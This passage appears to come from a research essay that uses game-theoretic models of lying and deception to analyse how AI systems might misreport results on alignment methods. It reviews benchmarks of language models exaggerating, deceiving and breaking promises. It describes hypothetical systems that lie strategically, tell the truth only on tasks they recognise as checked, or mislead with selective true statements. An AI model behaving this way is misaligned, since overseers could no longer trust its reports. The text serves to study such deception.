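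A sender can use up its reputation by lying and then rebuild it by telling the truth. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, every type of sender sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth while readers are still learning, and the type with the highest lying cost tells the truth most often. Because even that type sometimes lies, one exposed lie doesn't reveal that a sender is one of the other types. The other types lie every time only when readers are almost sure that they are facing the most honest type, and then restore their reputation with a run of truthful reports. Pei also proves that, in any equilibrium that is best for the sender, no type mixes truth and lies in every circumstance. A sender's conduct changes with its record, so a rate of lying that readers measured in one period may not hold in the next.

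Pei calls senders ethical if their lying cost exceeds the gain from an adoption. Adding ethical senders makes it easier for the others to lie, but only if the ethical senders' lying costs are not too high. If readers think that a sender might have a very high lying cost, ethical senders with lower costs can do well by imitating that type, which limits how often they are willing to lie. The other senders can lie safely only while they resemble ethical ones, so they also have fewer opportunities to lie. If this carries over to AI systems, mild honesty training would partly benefit the systems on which it failed, because readers would credit them with a reluctance to lie that they didn't have. Training that left some systems with a very strong aversion to lying could reduce that benefit.

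In Pei's model, readers always learn the truth. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) consider readers who are unsure of both the facts and the sender, and find that even an endless series of messages may not settle either question. A sender who wants readers to take the wrong action can choose messages that a truthful sender would plausibly have sent if the facts had been different.

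Suppose a system runs many experiments on one method, and each experiment points to the right conclusion 75 per cent of the time. If the method is sound, an honest system will report favourable results in about 75 per cent of experiments. If the method is unsound, a hostile system can produce the same rate by reversing every result. A reader who began with even odds on the method and 90 per cent confidence that the system was honest ends up 90 per cent confident that the method is sound. More experiments don't help, because the reports are equally likely under both explanations.

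### Evidence that could still tell the types apart

A record distinguishes an honest sender from a strategic one if the strategic sender would have behaved differently. Checks on important tasks meet this condition when the system cannot tell which tasks will be checked. If half of the methods are unsound and a strategic system calls them all sound, each randomly checked report that turns out to be true doubles the odds that the system is honest. Five such reports would raise the laboratory's confidence in its honesty from 90 per cent to 99.7 per cent, and a single false report would show that the system was strategic, provided it was not an honest mistake. But if the system recognises the checks and reports truthfully only then, the same five results leave the figure at 90 per cent.

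A laboratory could also raise the reward for lying in steps. On the third view, an honest sender stays truthful at every step, whereas a sender with a quadratic lying cost inflates its reports more each time. Truthful reports at every step would be evidence against a quadratic cost but would not prove a fixed disposition, since a fixed or proportional cost can also keep reports exact until the reward passes some threshold. The test therefore has to reach the stakes at which the laboratory intends to rely on the system, where simulated rewards may not be convincing.

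Comparing many separately trained systems would give a more direct answer. If honesty is a disposition that training either instils or fails to instil, some systems should report accurately and others should report whatever serves them best, with few in between. If training instils a lying cost, inflation should vary smoothly across systems. Strategic systems that shade their numbers to look honest would blur this contrast, but the manipulations that Gneezy and colleagues used could help identify them. Experimenters could vary how common perfect methods are, or whether the system is told that its reader already knows the truth. If a system then exaggerated by a different amount while the true value and the reward stayed the same, a lying cost that depends only on the distance between the report and the truth could not explain the change.

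Developers can also look inside an AI system, which readers of human advice cannot do with an adviser. A linear probe like Bottman and Oblomkov's could expose a strategic system whose reports had all been accurate so far, if it showed that the system represented one answer while preparing to give another. But developers can fit such a probe only on questions whose answers they know, so they would have to assume that it also works on questions they cannot check.

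## View four: penalising false statements leaves misleading true ones

Suppose an AI system runs 20 tests on an alignment method, and the method passes 19. It fails the only test in which the model under study could switch off its own monitoring. The system reports that the method "passed 19 of 20 tests". The statement is true, but a reader who knows nothing more will probably rely on the method too heavily. On the fourth view, honesty training still allows such reports, because it stops the system from making false statements but doesn't change what it wants readers to do.

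### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the sender believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of its words. It defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the reader with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. An observer needs to know only the language and what the sender believes to identify a lie, but also needs a model of how the reader interprets each message to identify deception.

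The report about the 20 tests deceives readers without lying. Lies can also fail to deceive, as with the inflated reports of the first view, because readers who know the usual inflation subtract it. Sobel gives the more familiar examples of sellers who exaggerate and letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities, when the audience expects this and discounts the claims. An exact report would deceive these readers, because they would discount it too.

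Sobel uses a third term, damage, for a message that leads the reader to a worse decision than another message would have. Penalising lies can cause damage. In the cheap-talk example with a bias of 0.1 and a cut at 0.3, readers respond to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. If a method is worth 0.35, the true report, "high", leaves the reader 0.30 away from the right action, while the false report, "low", would leave the reader only 0.20 away. The false report would also serve the reader better for every other method worth between 0.3 and 0.4.

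### A separate cost for each

*Truth and Deception*, by Jeremy Bertomeu and Edwige Cheynel, gives the sender one cost for lying and another for deceiving. When the sender knows t exactly, its payoff is

a − (c/2)(m − t − x)² − (e/2)(a − t)².

Here a is the reader's estimate of t after reading the report m. The sender gains from a higher estimate whatever the truth is, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The accepted language prescribes the report t + x, where x is the language's error. In the alignment case, t + x could be the method's score on a standard set of tests, which overrate some methods and underrate others. The sender knows both t and x. The parameter c sets the sender's penalty for departing from the prescribed report, and e sets its penalty for leaving the reader with a wrong estimate.

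Suppose that t and x each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With c = 1 and e = 0, the payoff contains t and x only as a sum, so the sender gives the same report for a good method that the tests score accurately as for a weak one that they overrate. Half of the variation in its reports comes from the language's error, so readers move their estimate by only 0.5 for each unit of the report. An extra unit of exaggeration therefore gains the sender 0.5 and adds c times the current exaggeration to its lying cost, so the sender exaggerates by 0.5/c. A higher c would reduce the exaggeration, but readers would learn no more, because the reports would still contain all of the language's error.

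The table gives results for several pairs of costs, calculated from the model's equilibrium. Information conveyed is the percentage by which the report reduces the reader's expected squared error.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Language error passed on | Information conveyed | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 72% | 0.38 |
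| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 97% | 52% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 11% | 99% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11% | 99% | 0.86 |

A deception cost gives the sender a reason to correct the language's error. For example, two methods might both score 1.5 on the tests when one is worth 1.5 and the other 0.5. With c = 1 and no deception cost, readers estimate both at 0.75. With a deception cost of e = 1, they estimate the better method at 1.09 and the worse one at 0.81. With e = 10, their estimates are 1.49 and 0.59, close to the true values.

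A higher lying cost works against this correction by discouraging every departure from the prescribed report, including those that would help the reader. When c rises from 1 to 10 at e = 1, exaggeration nearly disappears, but the information conveyed falls from 72 to 52 per cent. A higher deception cost increases both exaggeration and the information conveyed. As reports become more accurate, readers respond to them more strongly, so the sender gains more from each unit of exaggeration. The deception cost doesn't restrain this exaggeration, because readers can predict and subtract it.

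The information conveyed depends only on the ratio of e to c, so the last two rows of the table have the same figure. The exaggeration depends on c itself. This explains the odd result in *Truth and Deception* that, for any fixed e above zero, reports reveal nearly everything as c approaches zero. When the penalty for departing from the language is tiny, a sender can filter out all of the language's error, but little restrains its exaggeration. At c = 0.01 and e = 1, the average exaggeration is 99, on a scale where about two-thirds of methods lie between −1 and 1. When c is exactly zero, the sender can convey only coarse categories, as in cheap talk. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally.

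### Which penalties work best

Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the best way to get nearly full information is to combine a very high cost of deception with some tolerance for lying. In this example, as e grows without limit, the best lying cost for the sender is 1, and the sender's expected loss then approaches 1. With a tiny lying cost, the sender would convey as much information but lose far more. However, the sender and the reader disagree about penalties, because a higher deception cost informs the reader better but always hurts the sender.

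Bertomeu and Cheynel add a joint term to the penalty, which makes it heavier when a report is both untrue and misleading and lighter when departing from the prescribed report reduces the reader's error. With c = 1, e = 10 and a weight of 6 on this term, the report conveys 95 per cent of the information, the sender's expected loss falls from 0.86 to 0.06, and the exaggeration falls from 0.91 to 0.24. As e grows, a suitable joint term brings the reader close to full information with almost no loss to the sender.

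*Truth and Deception* does not discuss AI training, so applying it there is an inference. A grading rubric is an imperfect language in the model's sense, because the answer it prescribes only partly reflects what the reader needs to know. A grader who applied the rubric strictly would penalise a system for correcting a test score it knew was too high, but would give full marks to "passed 19 of 20 tests", even if that was misleading. Heavier penalties under that rubric would make the useful correction rarer without discouraging the misleading answer.

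### Vague claims and silence

In Kartik's basic lying-cost model, the sender has to name an exact number. An extension also lets it say nothing, or claim only that the true value lies in a certain range, such as "between 0.5 and 1". The sender bears no lying cost if it stays silent or gives a range that contains the true value. If the range excludes the true value, Kartik suggests applying the cost of claiming the point in the range nearest to the true value. To keep the analysis simple, he assumes that the sender always wants the reader to believe the value is as high as possible.

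A system would gain from being vague if readers took its statements at face value. Suppose b = 1, k = 10, and a method's true value is 0.5. If the system gives a number, it reports about 0.6, readers correctly act on 0.5, and its total loss is 1.10. If it says "between 0.5 and 1" and readers act on the midpoint, 0.75, its loss is only 0.56. Systems assessing methods with other values would gain from similar ranges, so they would stop giving exact numbers.

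Kartik shows that the original equilibrium survives if readers are sceptical. Such readers treat a vague claim as a claim of the lowest value in the range, and they treat silence as if the method were worthless. They treat "between 0.5 and 1" as a report of 0.5, which they discount to 0.40. The system's loss is then 1.21, so it does better to report 0.6. No sender gains by being vague, and readers can again correct inflated numbers. As k grows without limit, reports approach the exact truth.

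The best reply to the fourth view is that a reader who treats every omission as bad news would respond to "19 of 20 tests" by assuming the worst about the twentieth. But this works only if readers know that the system has the information it is leaving out. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium when the reader can't be sure that the sender is informed.

Suppose that a system never makes a false statement, that it wants readers' estimate of a method's value to be as high as possible, and that its experiments produced no result in one case out of four. When it has a result, it can report the exact value or stay silent. Readers cannot treat silence as a value of zero, because some silent systems have no result, and their methods are worth 0.5 on average. In equilibrium, readers respond to silence with an estimate of 1/3, and the system stays silent about every method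 it knows to be worth less than that, which accounts for half of all silences. If the experiments produced no result in only one case out of 100, the system would still hide every method it knew to be worth less than 0.09, whereas a lying cost exposes the worst methods first.

### Advice in the form of a probability

AI systems often give advice as a probability, which a single outcome can rarely prove false. A system that gives a method a 70 per cent chance of being sound may have been right even if the method turns out to be unsound. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) therefore measure honesty over many cases. A sender is calibrated if the event happens in 70 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a 70 per cent chance. Their sender incurs a cost that grows with the gap between the claimed and the actual frequency.

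Guo and Shmaya tested one real forecaster in this way. The property website Redfin labels some listings "hot homes", meaning that each has at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They collected 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer in that time.

When the cost of miscalibration is high, readers can believe the sender's stated probabilities, but the sender doesn't have to reveal everything it knows. In Kartik's model, a sender avoids the lying cost only by reporting the exact truth. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a sender can also avoid the miscalibration cost by grouping cases together and reporting the group's true average.

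Suppose a system evaluates 200 methods and knows which 60 are sound. The laboratory adopts a method if it is at least 60 per cent likely to be sound, because an unsound method does one and a half times as much harm as a sound one does good. The system gains 1 from each adoption. It can give each of the 60 sound methods and 40 of the unsound ones a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and give the other 100 a zero chance. Both claims are perfectly calibrated. The laboratory adopts 100 methods, and the harm from the 40 unsound ones cancels the good from the 60 sound ones. This is the looser code that Eilat and Neeman found when deception is infinitely costly, and here too the laboratory gains nothing from the advice.

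Scepticism doesn't help here, because a high cost of miscalibration makes the claim of 60 per cent true, and a laboratory that treated it as a zero would be wrong. Guo and Shmaya prove that when the cost is high enough, this kind of grouping is the only strategy a sender would choose if both sides reason carefully about each other's choices.

A lower penalty can leave the laboratory better off. Suppose the system loses 1.25 times the gap between claimed and actual frequency on each method. A claim of 60 per cent is then no longer believable if the laboratory always acts on it, because the system gains 1 and loses only 0.75 by adding one more unsound method to the group. A claim of 80 per cent is believable, because adding an unsound method loses the system 1, as much as it gains. The system can make this claim about the 60 sound methods and 15 unsound ones, and the laboratory comes out ahead.

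It isn't certain to do so. The system gains just as much by claiming 60 per cent if the laboratory then adopts only three-quarters of the methods in the group, and the laboratory again gains nothing. Guo and Shmaya find both more extreme claims and less responsive readers when lying costs are low. They suggest that Airbnb's "superhost" label works partly because its standard is extreme. Superhosts cancel less than 1 per cent of bookings, so two guests who have both had cancellations already have good reason to doubt the label. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) likewise finds that allowing a larger calibration error doesn't always make the person who relies on the predictions worse off.

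Checking past forecasts for calibration doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) describes a place where each day has an 80 per cent chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. Over ten days, this forecaster passes the calibration test, and so does one who blurs these forecasts to 60 and 40 per cent. A forecaster who claims 100 and 0 per cent fails.

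The blurred forecasts are much less useful. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.16 for the truthful forecaster and 0.24 for the blurred one. A constant forecast of 50 per cent would give 0.25 and also pass. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert can pass the test in the long run with any forecasts that blur the truthful ones in this way. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the expert's best payoff equals the most it could get by publicly committing to a reporting rule in advance. Jain and Perchet also cite an earlier result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass.

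### What a penalty on misleading readers would require

Lying penalties are easier to administer than deception penalties. Bertomeu and Cheynel observe that an authority can enforce a lying penalty by comparing a statement with a shared language, whereas enforcing a deception penalty requires the more complex task of assessing how somebody reached a decision. American securities law has elements of both. The regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, but damages at trial usually depend on the losses the misstatement caused.

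Developers who wanted to penalise an AI system for misleading its readers would have to know what the readers concluded and what they should have concluded. They could ask a test reader for an estimate after each report, but choosing that reader is difficult. The US Federal Trade Commission judges deceptive practices from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably, and Sobel points out that a reasonable reader could be either credulous or fully rational. If developers trained the system with credulous test readers, the deception penalty would become a lying cost based on how far each report was from the truth, and actual readers who kept discounting the system's reports would undervalue its methods.

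Establishing what readers should have concluded is harder. In the model, the standard is the sender's own best estimate, which developers cannot see, but they can use outcomes instead. On average, the squared gap between the reader's estimate and the outcome equals the squared gap between the reader's estimate and the sender's best estimate, plus an amount the report cannot change. Penalising readers' errors therefore gives the system the same incentive as penalising deception.

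Such a penalty would also discourage the blurring that calibration tests allow. In the example with 200 methods, suppose the system loses E times the squared gap between its claim and the outcome. If it assigned a 60 per cent chance to an unsound method, it would lose 0.36E and gain 1 from the adoption. If E were above about 2.8, the system would do best to report exactly what it knew. The penalty works fully here because the laboratory either adopts a method or doesn't. Where the reader's action varies smoothly with the report, a squared penalty would leave some inflation, as in the first view.

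Developers can apply this penalty to forecasts that resolve within weeks and to test cases where they planted the flaws. They cannot apply it to a claim about how an alignment method will work on a much more capable successor, because the outcome is not available until the laboratory has already relied on the method. Using expert judgement in place of the outcome would bring back the problem of evaluation simulators.

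For some of these claims, developers could use a penalty that doesn't depend on the outcome. Sobel's definition compares the belief a message produces with the belief another available message would have produced. A developer could show a test reader the system's report, ask for an estimate, then show the reader the full experimental logs and ask again. The penalty would grow with the change in the estimate. If the estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.4 when the reader learned which test the method had failed, the developer would know that "passed 19 of 20 tests" was misleading, even if nobody yet knew whether the method was sound. This penalty requires complete logs and a reader who can understand them. If only the system recognised a flaw, the logs wouldn't change the reader's estimate, and the developer would detect no deception.

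## How language models report when exaggeration pays

The four views make different predictions about a model that would gain by exaggerating: it will exaggerate by a steady margin, exaggerate mainly where nobody can check, tell the exact truth if it is honest, or make vague and selective statements. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested these predictions by having language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game.

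### The adviser benchmark

In each trial, a model received a true value t, drawn at random between 0 and 1 and written to six decimal places, and a bias b. The researchers told the model that it would do best if the receiver's action was close to t + b, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. The model could write anything in the message but could not add an explanation. The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with the same 200 true values for each.

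They also varied the wording of the prompt. A neutral prompt stated the two sides' payoff formulas. A payoff-maximising prompt told the model that its objective was to maximise its own payoff. An honesty prompt still gave the payoff formula, but described the model as an adviser and told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

The researchers fixed their plan for testing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B before collecting any data. These tests took 12,000 calls. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. With several follow-up tests, the total came to 39,569 calls. Llama broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its messages, above the 10 per cent limit set in advance, so the researchers left it out of the averages.

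A program called a decoder played the reader. It used some of a model's messages to learn how they related to the true values, then estimated t from the rest. The researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and scored the messages by how much they reduced uncertainty about which bin contained t, from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (no uncertainty left).

The models reported the true value plus the bias, so a model with t = 0.5 and b = 0.04 would typically write 0.54. The cheap-talk equilibrium would have required them to report ranges instead. When b was 0, every model reported t exactly. When b was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of t + b. A line fitted to the reports at each bias had a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about b.

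| Bias b | Models' information score | Score of the best cheap-talk equilibrium | Ratio | Sender's median loss | Sender's loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the decoder learned to subtract the exaggeration and estimated t almost correctly. This left the models with a loss close to b². Prompt wording made a negligible difference, even between the payoff-maximising and honesty versions.

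The rule of adding b does not fully explain the table. A sender that always followed it would score close to 1 at every bias, but the models' scores fall to 0.82. The ceiling explains only part of this drop. At b = 0.12, reporting 1 whenever t + b exceeded 1 would add at most about 0.0005 to the reader's squared error, but the models' median loss exceeds b² by 0.0019. Some reports at the larger biases must have departed from t + b for other reasons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues interpret the falling score as support for the theory's prediction that a larger bias reduces information. But in the theory, information is lost because reports become coarser, and the models' reports were not coarse.

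### An error in the decoder

The researchers found two mistakes in their planned analysis. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from these numbers to the true values. This works for bare numbers such as 0.54, but in a follow-up test, described below, models wrote other kinds of messages. The decoder treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and placed both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the ranges of the seven-range equilibrium, correct to six decimal places, in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder gave it a score of 0.17 and detected only two ranges.

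The second mistake was in the method for counting ranges, which added a fixed penalty for each extra range to avoid finding patterns in noise. The penalty was about 5.3 per range, while the total variation in 200 values between 0 and 1 is only about 17. The method could therefore never count more than two ranges, even if a sender used seven perfectly.

The corrected decoder treats numbers, ranges and labels separately and gives GPT-5.5 six ranges and a score of 0.54, compared with 0.53 in equilibrium. The researchers also added a check without a decoder, in which a program extracts the range stated in a message and tests whether it is one of the equilibrium ranges and contains the true value.

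The finding that models report t + b does not depend on these corrections, because nearly all the messages behind it were bare numbers, which the original decoder could read. A third decoder, which compared messages by their meaning as text, classed the same reports as almost uninformative because it could not measure the size of a written number.

### Telling models the number of ranges

In the follow-up test, the researchers told each model how many ranges the best equilibrium has at its bias, but not where the cuts fall. In a control, they gave a number two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. A model might notice this if it worked out the cuts itself, but not if it simply followed the instruction. The table gives the share of messages that stated a range from the true equilibrium, with the lowest and highest figures across the four biases.

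| Model | Told the correct number | Told a number too high by two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four older models | under 1% | under 1% |

All four reasoning models could produce the equilibrium ranges, and none of the older models could. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that sometimes overrode the wrong number and gave the true ranges. GPT-5.5 mostly complied, sending labels such as "Interval 9". Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 calculated the equilibrium or reproduced a pattern for whatever number it received. The formula for the cuts is standard, so it was probably in the models' training data.

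None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium unless prompted. They had little reason to, because once a reader has learned a sender's habits, the sender loses less by revealing everything. Giving models the correct number of ranges raised their loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers therefore say that the benchmark does not show what these models would do when being vague helps the sender.

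They list other limits. The game has one evenly distributed fact and a bias that both sides know, which is much simpler than real advice. The decoder is an idealised reader. Some of the control data are missing, including more than half of GPT-5.5's messages at b = 0.12. Models also differed in how well they understood the game. The reasoning models correctly gave both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 cases and the older models in 39 of 60, and Llama made most of the errors.

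The experiments are also limited as evidence about honesty training, because the researchers supplied the bias in the prompt, whereas the system in the alignment example would have acquired its bias in training. A model may treat a payoff formula in a prompt as the rules of a game, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it reports when its own training favours one answer.

### People exaggerate too, but less uniformly

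Economists have run similar games with people since the 1990s. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) used true values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the receiver choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The sender's ideal action was higher than the receiver's by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the session. As the theory predicts, people conveyed less information when this gap was larger. But they conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call over-communication.

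The clearest case is the largest conflict, where the theory predicts that messages convey nothing, so receivers who heard "5" should have assumed an average true value of 5. In fact, the true value behind a "5" was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent, and it averaged 3.25. Senders who named their ideal action would explain the first percentage, since a sender who knows that the true value is 1 wants an action of 5. Truthful senders would explain the second.

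Cai and Wang found both types among their participants and could assign about three-quarters of them to a consistent type. Some senders always told the truth, and others named their preferred action, which is the best choice against a receiver who believes everything. Some receivers did believe everything, while others subtracted the bias. Average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction because the gains and losses from mismatched pairs roughly cancelled out.

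The language models behaved like the human senders who name their preferred action, but far more consistently. At the smallest bias, almost all of their reports followed the same rule. A reader could correct for the models' exaggeration by subtracting one number, but would have to allow for a mixture of types when reading human messages, as in the third view.

Economists often explain over-communication by limited reasoning. As Lafky, Lai and Lim describe these accounts, the least sophisticated senders tell the truth, and each further level of reasoning removes only part of the over-communication. A sender one level up assumes the receiver is credulous and reports t + b. A sender who expected receivers to allow for this would exaggerate more.

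Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, also found some evidence for a lying cost. They tracked senders' eyes during a similar game, and pupils dilated more when the lie was larger. Either guilt or the mental effort of working out a convincing lie could explain this, and the researchers think the eye movements fit effort better.

Human exaggeration may also depend on experience and on the form of the message. Cai and Wang found no clear trend in exaggeration over 31 rounds. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders competed for one receiver's attention, and exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. The adviser benchmark gave each model a single message and no feedback, so it could not have revealed such escalation.

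Minozzi and Woon (2025) later tested, in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, whether over-communication occurs only because experimenters make people send numbers. Their 74 participants played with a hidden target between −100 and 100. Half of the groups sent a number and the others typed a message in their own words. The correlation between the target and the receiver's action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers, so free text conveyed more. The models in the adviser benchmark could also have written in words but nearly always chose numbers.

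Researchers have not settled whether language models share these human habits for the same reasons. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) says that whether models reproduce, amplify or weaken these habits is still under study.

### What a report of t + b could mean

The benchmark appears at first to support the first view. In Kartik's equilibrium, senders inflate their reports by b/k, so a sender with k = 1 also reports t + b, and readers subtract b, as the decoder did.

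But a sender with no lying cost would send the same reports if it expected the reader to believe them. The earlier formula for the best inflation, (s + b)/(1 + k), equals b whenever the sender expects the reader to subtract s = kb. Any value of k therefore fits the data if the sender expects the matching discount, and the prompts did not specify how the reader would interpret the message.

The models may not have considered the receiver at all. The prompt gave them a target for the receiver's action, and a model could have just written down that target. If so, a message of "0.54" may not have been a false statement. The prompt asked only for a message, not a statement of t, so "0.54" could mean "the true value is 0.54" or "choose 0.54". Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with human participants by using messages of the form "The number I received is X".

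The uniformity of the reports makes the lying-cost reading less likely. A sender in Kartik's equilibrium inflates by between 0.008 and 0.012 at b = 0.01 only if k is between 0.83 and 1.25. Nearly all the reports at that bias were inflated by that much, though they came from models that several companies had trained in different ways. It would be a coincidence if all of that training had produced a dislike of misreporting almost exactly as strong as the payoff written in the prompt. If the models wrote down the target, the match would not be a coincidence.

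The prompt's wording had no effect, which is also hard to explain if honesty training left a lying cost. A reminder that honesty is important would presumably have increased that cost. Doubling k from 1 to 2 would halve the inflation, which the benchmark would easily have detected.

In this game, at b = 0.01, a sender that expected the reader to believe it would have told the truth if it had a fixed cost above 0.0001 per lie, or a proportional cost with k above 0.02. If the models expected to be believed and had either kind of cost, it was no higher than these thresholds. The models also did not behave like senders who never lie, unless their messages were recommendations and not claims about t.

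### Tests that would separate the explanations

Experimenters could tell the model how the reader will respond. The table gives the inflation each type of sender would choose at b = 0.1, calculated from the formula above. The higher stakes in the last column reduce the effective k from 1 to 0.25.

| Type of sender | Reader believes every report | Reader subtracts 0.1 | Reader subtracts 0.1, stakes four times as high |
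|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost with k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| No lying cost, allows for the reader | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Writes down the action it wants | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reports in the adviser benchmark fit an inflation of b, which appears in three of the four rows. A model with a lying cost of 1 should halve its inflation when told that the reader believes every report. A model that has no lying cost and thinks strategically should double its inflation when told that the reader subtracts 0.1. A model whose inflation stays the same in every condition is probably writing down the target.

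Raising the stakes convincingly is harder. Multiplying a payoff formula by four changes nothing that a model would experience, so the model might reasonably respond as before. Experimenters could instead describe larger consequences or train models with larger rewards.

Reports near 1 would provide another test. Suppose b = 0.12 and k = 1. In Kartik's equilibrium, senders with true values above 0.834 all report 1, and nobody reports a number between 0.954 and 1. A sender that simply reports its preferred action reports t + 0.12 until the true value t reaches 0.88. The two senders' reports therefore differ when t is between 0.834 and 0.88, where the second sender reports numbers from 0.954 up to 1. Above 0.88, a model that adds the bias mechanically might even report a number such as 1.05, which no receiver could choose as an action.

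Reports near 0 would also help distinguish the two kinds of sender. With a true value of 0.05, a sender in the same equilibrium would report about 0.13, while one that writes down its preferred action would report 0.17.

These two tests need no new experiment, because Hasani Balyani and colleagues have published every message. About nine of the 200 true values in each condition should be between 0.834 and 0.88, which would give nearly 200 reports at the largest bias across the seven models and three wordings.

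A fifth test could vary the meaning of the message by asking half of the models to complete the sentence "the true value is" and the other half to complete "I recommend an action of". Models reluctant to make false statements would inflate the first number less than the second. If training had left no such reluctance, they would inflate both equally.

### The price of honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, and varied the cost of being honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate wrote. You can correct the manager and lose a raise, or accept the praise and say nothing. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000 and recorded which option each model recommended.

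The models were Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When the open models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time, and they tended to favour it less as the loss from choosing it grew.

Some lying cost could explain this, but the model had only two options, so the data have the same weakness as the human experiments with two messages. If each dilemma had its own threshold at which the model switched from honesty to deception, the share of honest answers across many dilemmas would fall smoothly even though each answer was either fully honest or fully deceptive. A dilemma that let the model claim all, half or none of the credit would be more informative, because experimenters could see whether the claim grew with the raise.

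Asking the models to reason before answering made them more honest, and the open models became more honest the longer they reasoned. In experiments with people, by contrast, time to think tends to reduce honesty. The content of the reasoning explained only part of the effect. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict a Gemma model's recommendation from its reasoning with the ending removed. The predictions were right about 97 per cent of the time when the recommendation was honest but only 53 per cent when it was deceptive, about as good as guessing.

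Rewording the dilemma, generating the answer again or adding random noise to the model's internal activations often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one, but rarely the reverse. The dilemmas on which reasoning helped also varied between models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's internal states, so any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to move the model toward honesty.

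This does not fit the third view well, because these models were mostly honest, sometimes deceptive, and could change their answer when a few words changed. A laboratory could reduce that variation by averaging over several rewordings, but a reader who relied on one report could not.

The study measured what models recommend to somebody else, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how a model would act under pressure. The adviser benchmark gives some reason to doubt that models would act as they recommend, because its reasoning models exaggerated too. A payoff formula may not be as clearly a moral question as a dilemma about taking credit for a colleague's work.

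### Broken promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies promises instead of reports, using six standard games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In one, players choose how many tokens to put into a common fund, which is multiplied and divided equally, so each player gains by contributing less than the others. In all six games, players first announce an action in public and then choose an action in private. The announcements are not binding.

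The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in groups of three, four and five players. On average, the models broke their announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most models were between 54 and 68 per cent. Group size made almost no difference. In games with only two possible actions, models broke their announcement more than 70 per cent of the time when doing so was profitable.

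GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for signs that the model knew it was breaking its word, and found none in most cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that models mostly maximise payoffs without reflecting on the promise, and that deliberate deception is less common. However, the lack of such signs is only weak evidence that a model was unaware, because reasoning poorly predicted deceptive answers in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

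The figure of 56.6 per cent overstates dishonesty in one respect and may understate it in another. The researchers assigned the announcements, so a model that departed from one had not chosen to say something false. Some of the assigned actions were also bad for the whole group, so breaking those announcements could help everybody. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But if models had chosen their own announcements, one with a lying cost might have announced only what it meant to do, and another might have used its announcements to mislead the other players. The experiment could not detect either behaviour because the announcements were assigned.

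The measure also counts every departure equally. In the token game, a player who announced 5 tokens and gave 4 counts the same as one who gave none. The size of the departures would be better evidence than their frequency of a lying cost that rises with the size of the lie.

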